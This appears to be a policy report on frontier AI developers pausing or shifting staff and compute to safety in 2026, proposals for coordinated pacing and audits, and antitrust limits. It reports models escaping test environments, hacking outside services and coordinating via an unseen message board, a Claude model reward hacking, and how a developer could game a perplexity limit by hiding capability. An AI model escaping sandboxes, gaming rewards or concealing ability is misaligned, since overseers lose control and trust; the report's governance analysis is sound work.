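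Three promises from two companies are too few to prove that competition always makes developers break their word. They better fit the narrower conclusion that a developer will keep a promise if it can manage the burden, but drop or reinterpret one that might make it lose to its rivals. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it kept its ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what its rivals did, but gave up the open-ended promise to pause.

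Nobody promised a fixed number of staff. The 5–10% for security was only an estimate of what the work would need, and OpenAI's main pledge to its safety team was of compute. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which they think would cost relatively little. Such a commitment would be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because it does not depend on a disputed test result or on what rivals are doing. It would still need a fixed definition of safety work, so that Anthropic could not meet it by relabeling other work as safety.

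## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough. Both companies slowed some of their work that year anyway. These slowdowns are the closest thing to a test of whether a frontier developer can hold back and stay competitive, but they are a poor test because they happened at about the same time and mostly lasted only a few weeks.

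### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services, and that the agents had worked together for months through a message board OpenAI's staff did not know about. Nolan reported that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in afterwards, thought the models were trying to get a high test score and not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

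OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Forlini said this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

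Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model and that the new safeguards made it safe enough to release.

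The September pause followed another escape. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI later gave the pause's dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools on research computers | Briefly, then project by project |
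| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | From August 7, project by project |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks, until August 28 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |

It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have paused without the Hugging Face break-in. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, and its policy required stronger protection for a Critical model. But the break-in came first, and OpenAI admitted that it had added urgency.

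Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. Axios reported her view that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Steven Adler was less satisfied, and told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. The September escape supports Adler's view, since it came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under new rules meant partly to keep models off the internet. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would go further and give frontier models no internet access during training.

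### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much time or money it had lost. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue, which The Next Web reported was running at more than $40 billion a year in August, so the lost time probably mattered much more than the money.

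If both pauses had stopped all progress, they would have caused a delay of about 25 days, a little over half of the 1.5 months that the simple cost model gives for moving half the capabilities staff to safety for six months. The delay to research as a whole was probably shorter, because pretraining and many smaller experiments could continue in August. A particular model could still have been delayed longer. If OpenAI's next release depended on the largest reinforcement learning run, each day that run was on hold could have delayed the release by a day.

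The September pause was shorter than the August one but covered more. It stopped OpenAI from using its most capable models with tools, so its researchers may have had to work with weaker agents.

Monitoring could eventually slow progress as much as the pauses did, because it does not end. It uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, since a model has to attempt each task before software can score the attempt. If monitoring covered half of OpenAI's research compute and the company bought no extra chips, the compute left for research would fall by about 9%. In the simple cost model, that would slow progress by about 6%, or 20 days a year. If monitoring covered all research compute, the loss would be about 38 days a year. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts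 a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so it has to absorb the cost itself.

OpenAI did get a better-behaved model, but the pause explains little of the improvement. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which models faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, up from 59%. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining. Two weeks without reinforcement learning could not have produced most of that improvement. The pause more plausibly gave OpenAI time to work on the isolation and monitoring it needed before it could safely train the next model.

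### Whether OpenAI moved people to safety

OpenAI called the security work substantial, but it does not appear to have published how many people it reassigned. Altman said the company had redirected a significant amount of staff and compute, but he did not give a number either.

OpenAI reorganized its safety staff. Stan reported that in July Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the safety teams they would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

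The disputed breakup of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, happened at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, stayed to study the implications of self-improving AI. Nobody seems to have lost a job, so the change mostly affected who was responsible for each risk, not how many people worked on safety.

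Specialists who sit beside the engineers may find problems earlier and get them fixed faster. But without a separate team looking at all the risks together, it may be less clear who can insist on stopping a model. About a week after the reported breakup, OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, so it was still making such assessments, but this doesn't show whether they were as independent as before.

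Departures also reduced whatever OpenAI gained by moving staff to safety work. Researchers new to the field need experienced people to direct them, and four ethics and safety leaders, including Heidecke, had recently left. These departures are weak evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety in particular, because the 12 executives Business Insider counted as leaving in 2026 included people from finance and sales.

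The clearest shift at OpenAI was in compute. When OpenAI moved research onto more secure systems in August, it gave safety and alignment projects priority, while many Astra projects had to wait. For a few weeks, some safety researchers could run experiments when their colleagues in capabilities work could not. The priority affected only the order of the move and gave safety projects no lasting share of the chips, so the advantage would disappear once everyone had moved.

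### Anthropic's August position

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not need one. It said the safeguards in its risk report were enough, as long as it followed them. On August 31, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some hacking tests, after learning that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasted this pause with the company's earlier position. Anthropic replied that it had needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

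The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because pausing some environments is much less than pausing a model. But a rival that relied on the first statement would have thought Anthropic was training at full speed when it had probably stopped part of its training. That kind of mistake matters in an assurance game, where each developer would hold back if it knew the other was doing so. Both could keep building only because neither announced its pause in time.

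Anthropic had made smaller sacrifices earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments. Three days of training was a small loss for removing a bad habit, and the company would have lost more if it had noticed later.

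Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work in the spring and still released a safer version of its Mythos model in June. Most of them came from product teams, however, so the release is little evidence of what would happen if a company moved the same number of capabilities researchers.

In October METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public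 evidence suggested.

This weakens Anthropic's argument more than METR's agreement about the overall risk strengthens it. Anthropic had said it could keep going because its safeguards were good. If the models were safe because their abilities were limited, that protection shrinks with every stronger model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was also ambivalent, crediting the company with good decisions that required large sacrifices but judging its safety culture still inadequate.

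### Anthropic's steps in November

Anthropic held back much more in November, when it delayed pretraining its next model without an incident forcing it to. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses, a well-known pseudonymous commentator had written that companies should act "proactively" next time, according to Nolan. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei presented the delay as proactive. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary.

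Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic had better classifiers for detecting misuse, so Eadicicco and Rojas had each accurately described part of the same announcement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that some launches were delayed as a result. Dozens of technical staff had already left the core capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards in the preceding months. At least 100 more were now moving, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. No other developer's announcement in 2026 came as close to the redeployment this report examines.

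| Voluntary step | What it changes | Likely cost in research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the next pretraining run in January instead of November | Training | Up to six weeks, or more if extended |
| Holding back general releases | Release | Little, though it costs sales |
| Moving dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others | Staff | Continues until they return |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Use of AI in research | Perhaps two days per model |
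| Fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues | Security | Some staff and agent time |
| Giving embedded evaluators employee-like access | Outside oversight | Very little |

The delay to pretraining probably sets a developer back more than the staff moves do, at least in the short run. If Anthropic had 600 capabilities staff (an illustrative figure) and moved 120 of them, its research would slow by about 8.5% in the simple model, or 2.6 days a month. At that rate, it would take about 16 months to lose six weeks. The slowdown could be several times larger if senior leads are among those moved, since they decide what everyone else works on.

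Anthropic may not lose the full six weeks either. Its remaining researchers can keep improving their methods until January, and the model can then use any improvements they find. The reported steps do not include a transfer of compute, but postponing a large run frees the chips it would have used. The delay helps safety much more if those chips go to alignment experiments than if they go to customers or other capabilities work.

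The estimate that the 14-day wait loses two days of research assumes that each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the added speed. The loss would be greater if each new model brought a larger speedup, which is also when the extra time for checking would be most useful.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His description is fair, since six weeks is about 70% of a two-month lead. Anthropic's current policy probably did not require it to give up that much, since it was not clearly ahead and its rivals had not all shown that they had contained the risk. Anthropic went further than its promise, although earlier promises had weakened as competition grew. It had made its stock market debut less than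 two weeks before, which may have made this easier.

### Whether OpenAI lost ground

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks models by their overall score on a set of benchmarks. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first four weeks after OpenAI's second pause ended. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had passed Google.

| Date of ranking | Developer and model | Place |
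|---|---|---|
| October 28 | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users only) | First |
| November 17 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | First |
| November 17 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Second |
| November 18 | Google, Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

OpenAI had paused twice since July and was still in second place. Anthropic had paused some of its training in the summer and was in first. Whatever time they lost, both companies stayed in the leading group. This is roughly what the cost model would predict for a loss of at most 25 days, because leads among American developers are about that long and change hands often.

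The rankings can't show how much the pauses set the companies back, though. OpenAI might have been first without them, or it might have suffered a worse accident and had to stop for longer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not say when it had planned to release the model. Comparing the planned and actual release dates would be much more informative than comparing rankings.

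Anthropic is a poor comparison for OpenAI because it slowed down in the same summer. If two companies each lose three weeks, neither falls behind the other, so comparing them doesn't show how much either lost. Google looks like a better comparison. It released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, a period that began at about the time OpenAI's second pause ended. But Constantin reported that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap, so Google might have caught up even if OpenAI had never paused.

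Rankings also lag behind research because they cover models that developers have released or shown to testers. The runs OpenAI held back in August were for future versions of Astra, so some of the setback may show up in models that come out in 2027.

The companies' stock market listings provide even less evidence. In August both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic listed in November, but OpenAI's listing was delayed. Anthropic had also paused training and moved staff, so holding back doesn't prevent a company from listing. OpenAI could have waited for many other reasons, including its finances and the state of the market.

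Anthropic's delay should be a better test than OpenAI's pauses. It has a planned length, it began when Anthropic was in first place, and neither OpenAI nor Google has announced a matching delay. If the next Claude model arrives about six weeks late and still competes with the best, other developers will find it harder to argue that a similar delay would leave them too far behind. If Anthropic starts the run early because a rival has pulled ahead, that will be evidence for their argument.

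## Proposals for developers to shift effort together, and how to check them

Anthropic's November delay could set it back by up to six weeks relative to OpenAI and Google. If all three had delayed by the same amount, none would have lost ground to the others. Similarly, in the simple cost model, a developer that moves half its capabilities researchers to safety for six months loses about 1.5 months. If every close rival does the same, a developer with a two-month lead still has it when the researchers go back. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on alignment "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

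An agreement also answers the replacement argument, as long as the careless rival signs it and keeps to it. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement will also need checks and penalties.

### What developers gain by pooling their work

Developers that shift staff to safety together can divide up the work. Suppose four developers each move 100 people, with 60 repairing the company's own training systems and 40 studying general problems, such as how to tell when a model is deceiving its testers. If the groups never talk to each other, 160 people could end up doing general research that 40 could have done. By splitting the general problems between them, they could study up to four times as many.

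The real gain would be smaller, because four separate groups would not choose identical projects. Some repetition is also useful, since a result is more trustworthy when a second team reaches it by a different method. If all four companies relied on the same detector, a model that learned to evade it at one could evade it at all of them.

This year's accidents show companies learning the same lesson separately. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems from test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. If these companies had shared a confidential log of accidents and near misses as they happened, some might have checked their test environments sooner.

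An agreement would also make it easier to share research. A developer that publishes its safety methods alone pays for work that its rivals use for free. If four developers all share, each contributes one set of findings and receives three. Pooling researchers would be harder, because people who work on a rival's newest model learn how the rival trained it. A joint team could use older or open-weight models instead, but it might miss problems that appear only in the most capable models.

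### The July statement

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. On July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous. The total reached 1,224 the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and had passed 1,300 by August 4. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026).

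The employees wrote that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

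The statement was therefore fairly easy to sign. The employees did not specify the tools, what would trigger a slowdown, or how slow it should be. Nor were they defying management, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The statement was probably most useful as information. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did could now see that many senior people at those rivals shared its worries.

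Some politicians asked for more than the employees had. New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter and called for mandatory rules in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

Amodei's essay of September 12 was more specific and proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators continuing access to its staff and systems. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps would not have to happen strictly in this order.

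Amodei wants developers to take enough time to align and protect each model, not to stop training models. He also wants outsiders to confirm that they have taken that time. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Musk and other industry leaders said that month that AI development needed to slow down. In January, Hassabis had tentatively backed a joint pause.

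These leaders agreed on the direction, but they did not agree to slow down by a given amount. Altman's firmest commitment was to the evaluators. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he also supported shared standards but warned against concentrating AI power among a few entities. A pact among the leading companies could concentrate power in this way.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed that frontier developers should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police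 yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, so signing it is poor evidence that someone would be willing to. Zuckerberg, for example, signed it but does not want to join a slowdown. The accord's most useful provision for joint pacing may be that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. They could negotiate pacing at those meetings, and an outside auditor could later check whether they keep to what they agree.

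### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI made a more measurable proposal in November. Pachocki published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. He suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on this and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

The measure is called perplexity. A model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

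loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better predictions lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". They also argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would be left behind.

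The structure resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, which also tied levels of ability to safeguards. The important change is that every developer would face the same limits, so reaching one would not put a careful company at a disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. These omissions matter more than the choice of measure, because without a limit and someone to check it, no developer has to change what it does.

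Publishing the figures did at least put OpenAI at some disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman hoped the companies could discuss perplexity as part of the standards work they had promised in the White House accord.

### What perplexity misses

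Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures, and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that basing a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and it is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where much of the year's bad behavior began.

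Models with similar perplexity can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference is about a year and a half of progress at the older pace of 15 points a year. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. On that reading, a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period.

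That would matter less now, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. A limit would slow much of today's progress, at least until developers found ways around it.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes one way to game a limit on perplexity. A model that never predicts the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but a developer could do something subtler, such as training a model with a loss of 1 (a perplexity of about 2.7) to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. The loss would rise to about 1.13 and the perplexity to about 3.1, so the model would look 14% worse although it had lost very little ability.

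To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Even then, it might be unclear what counts as gaming. Developers change their training objectives for good reasons, and they also change how they split text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well overall but one splits it into 80 tokens and the other into 100, the second will have the lower perplexity. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would fix that problem. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

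They support the proposal despite these faults, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they do not show that developers would be safer with no shared limit. A combined rule could cover perplexity and the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

### Limiting models or moving people

Most of these proposals limit what models can do or how fast they improve, but leave each developer free to decide what its researchers work on. A company that reaches a limit might move its capabilities staff to safety, because meeting the safety milestone would let it continue. Or it could keep them working on better training methods and save the results until the limit rises.

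Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang. Suppose a limit stops a developer from training stronger models for six months, and half of its normal progress comes from better methods (an illustrative figure). If its researchers keep working on those methods, the developer could make up about three months of progress soon after the limit is lifted, and its safety teams would face that progress almost at once. Rivals could also steal or copy the stored methods before then.

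Moving half the staff and half the compute to safety for six months would also put the developer about three months behind in the simple model, but with far less stored-up progress that could be released later. Larsen and colleagues note that a company can still move compute back, causing a spike in capabilities progress. In the simple model, this would return the developer from half speed to normal speed, but it would not make up the three months already lost.

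A capability limit and a redeployment would therefore work well together. The limit would stop a developer from training a dangerous model with its remaining staff and compute, and the redeployment would reduce the stored progress and provide people for the safety work. Larsen and colleagues would rather limit research on pretraining methods directly, but that would be hard to enforce because a good idea can come from a very small experiment.

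### The terms of a redeployment agreement

The table sketches an agreement that several developers might sign. The figures are illustrative, and competition law may rule out some of the terms.

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "A significant share" of staff | Capabilities work uses no more than 70% of the compute it used before the start, and safety work gets at least 30% of all research compute |
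| Safety work | Anything a company labels as safety | A published list of activities, with a fixed rule for mixed work |
| Start | When each company is ready | The same day for everyone, after auditors have recorded the starting figures |
| End | When the companies feel ready | After six months, with compute returning in monthly steps |
| Penalty | Public criticism | Loss of a deposit and of access to shared findings |

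An agreement to shift compute to safety needs both a cap on compute for capabilities work and a minimum for safety. If a company's research compute doubles every year, it grows by about 41% in six months. If the company then gave 30% of it to safety, capabilities work would still have about 99% as much compute as the company's total at the start. A cap based on the starting amount prevents this. But with only a cap, the company could sell the spare compute to customers instead of using it for safety, so the agreement also needs the minimum.

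The developers would also argue about whether to set a common level of safety effort or a common percentage cut in capabilities work. Suppose one already gives 20% of its staff and compute to safety, another gives 5%, and both agree to reach 30%. In the simple model, the first loses about 0.75 months of progress over six months and the second loses 1.6, so the more careful company gains ground. The second would probably prefer a common cut. If both cut capabilities work by an eighth, neither would gain on the other, but the second would give only 17% to safety. A common cut may therefore be easier to agree on, although a common level is better for safety.

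Developers should also agree on the share of capabilities staff to move, rather than the number of people. In the simple model, moving 100 researchers to safety would slow a company with 400 capabilities staff by about 11%, but a company with 1,000 by only about 4%.

Auditors need to record the starting figures before the companies know exactly how those figures will be used. Otherwise a company could list some of its safety researchers as capabilities staff in the month before the agreement and then "move" them back.

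A fixed end date for the shift is easy to check but may come before the safety work is finished. A milestone, such as a monitoring system catching a set share of planted misbehavior, is tied more closely to the safety work, but a company eager to resume building would have reason to choose an easy test. The developers could combine the two by setting a date and allowing an extension if an outside evaluator finds they have missed the milestone.

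The penalty has to be larger than the gain from cheating, and larger still if auditors miss some breaches. In the two-player game at D = 50, a developer gains 7.5 by building while its rival keeps its promise. If auditors catch one breach in four, the penalty must be above 30, almost a third of the prize. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty above about 8.3 is enough. Better checking would therefore deter cheating more than the threat of huge fines, which companies would be reluctant to accept.

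### Counting people, compute and agents

Headcount is the most obvious thing to count and the easiest to manipulate. Suppose a company with 600 capabilities staff promises to move 120 to safety but fills half the places by relabeling people who already repair faulty training environments. An auditor checking the organization chart would see all 120 moves, but in the simple model the slowdown would fall from about 8.5% to 4%, and safety work would gain only 60 people.

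Staff who move can also keep advising their old teams in the evenings, or the company can hire replacements. AI agents weaken the measure further, because at a company like OpenAI most of the research effort would stay behind if only people moved.

Compute is a better measure because agents need it too. Data centers normally record which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. An auditor can add up the jobs and compare the total with the number of chips the company owns or rents, so a large hidden project would leave a gap. The company could still hide work among the chips that serve customers, or rent capacity through another firm. The audit should start from all the computing capacity the company has bought or rented, not just the machines it labels as research.

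An auditor could check a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If a tenth of the compute labeled as safety work is used for capabilities work, a sample of 50 jobs, chosen in proportion to the compute they used, has a 99.5% chance of including at least one mislabeled job. Even if the auditor recognized only half of the mislabeled jobs, the chance of finding at least one would be about 92%. A small team could check a sample of this size every month.

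Work that serves both safety and capabilities is the hardest to classify. Suppose 10% of a company's research compute goes to pure safety work, 20% to mixed work such as repairing training environments, and 70% to pure capabilities work. Its safety share is 10% if mixed work doesn't count, 20% if half of it counts, and 30% if all of it does. If all of it counts, the company already meets the table's 30% minimum for safety work, and only the cap on capabilities work would require it to change.

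A fixed rule that counts mixed work at half would be crude, but it would treat every company alike. The signatories could also count mixed work in full only if the company shares the results with all of them. A company would then gain little advantage by labeling a valuable training improvement as safety work, since its rivals would get the improvement too. But sharing could speed up the whole group, so this rule would suit environment repairs better than general methods for making training more efficient.

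Compute records do not show whether the safety research is any good, so someone inside the company has to look at the work. A company could meet its quota by running the same tests thousands of times. It could also move only its weakest researchers to safety, and not the people who decide what everyone else works on.

### What embedded evaluators could confirm

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report accidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training process. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

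With that access, evaluators could largely confirm that a developer had moved staff to safety work. They could compare the staff list with the projects people are working on, and ask researchers whether their old managers still give them tasks. They could also sample the compute records to see whether safety teams are waiting for chips. They might have noticed the Superalignment team's compute shortage within months, whereas outsiders learned of it only after the team was disbanded.

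Evaluators could also protect commercial secrets. A developer would not want to show its compute records to a rival, but it could show them to an evaluator who tells the other signatories only whether the developer has met its quota. This works best if the same organization examines every signatory, because different evaluators might count mixed work differently. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare the two if its agreements allow it.

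The present arrangements have limits. Anthropic said in October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

Redactions do little harm to an agreement if the evaluator can still state plainly whether the company has complied. A narrow scope for the evaluation is a more serious problem, because an evaluator assigned to study a model's behavior may have no right to see the compute records. Delay can also undermine an agreement, since cooperation is harder to sustain when breaches take longer to detect. The signatories could solve this by letting evaluators send a short monthly notice of whether the company has complied and publish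 the full report later.

The comparison with banks is weaker on enforcement, because bank supervisors have legal powers while embedded evaluators have only the access a company has agreed to give them. If a company ended that access during a redeployment, its rivals would have good reason to suspect cheating, so the agreement should treat the loss of access as a breach.

### Developers outside the agreement

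An agreement between two or three leading developers protects each of them from the others, but not from companies that haven't signed. If OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed down together in October, for example, Google could have extended the lead it briefly held that month. How long the signers can keep staff on safety depends on their lead over the strongest company outside the agreement, so each close rival that joins allows a longer shift. Adding a company that is a year behind makes little difference at first.

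A developer that stays out of the agreement may catch up while the others are slower, and may also use the safety methods they publish. The signatories could keep some findings among themselves, but withholding a good safeguard would leave the outsider's models more dangerous. They could also agree to end the agreement early if an outsider was only, say, a month behind them. That would limit what they could lose, but it would let the least cooperative company determine when the agreement ended.

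Chinese developers are the largest group outside these proposals, and they are close enough in capability to limit how long American companies can slow down together. Open-weight models add to the problem because no agreement among companies can withdraw one after its release.

Amodei's third step is meant to deal with this. According to ABC News, he thinks the most feasible global agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be the hardest. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles.

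Research projects are much harder to count than missiles. Satellites can photograph a large data center, and its power use gives a rough idea of how heavily the chips are used, but neither shows whether the chips are training a stronger model or testing an old one. China would probably be far less willing than Anthropic to give foreign evaluators access to offices and internal systems.

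## What competition law says about rivals agreeing to slow down

An agreement to shift effort to safety works best if it specifies how much effort to shift, provides for outside checks and penalizes cheating. But those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had agreed to compete less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that under current US law a developer's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause. Felstead favors safety coordination and wants policymakers to allow it, so his only motive to exaggerate the obstacle may be to get it removed.

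### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree to do. The main US provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

An agreement does not have to be written or signed. Two chief executives who reach an understanding over dinner have made one if each has committed to it and knows the other has too. In a criminal case, prosecutors don't have to show that the companies carried it out.

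Courts use two main tests. Under the per se rule, a court finds an agreement illegal because of its type, without hearing the companies' reasons for it. The rule normally covers agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the court asks whether an agreement does competition more good than harm.

If four oil companies agree to pump 10% less each, the price of oil rises and customers lose, so a court finds the agreement illegal whatever the reasons for it. An agreement to develop AI more slowly can look similar, because developers compete on how good their models are as well as on price. A customer who pays the same $20 a month for a model that improves half as fast gets a worse deal.

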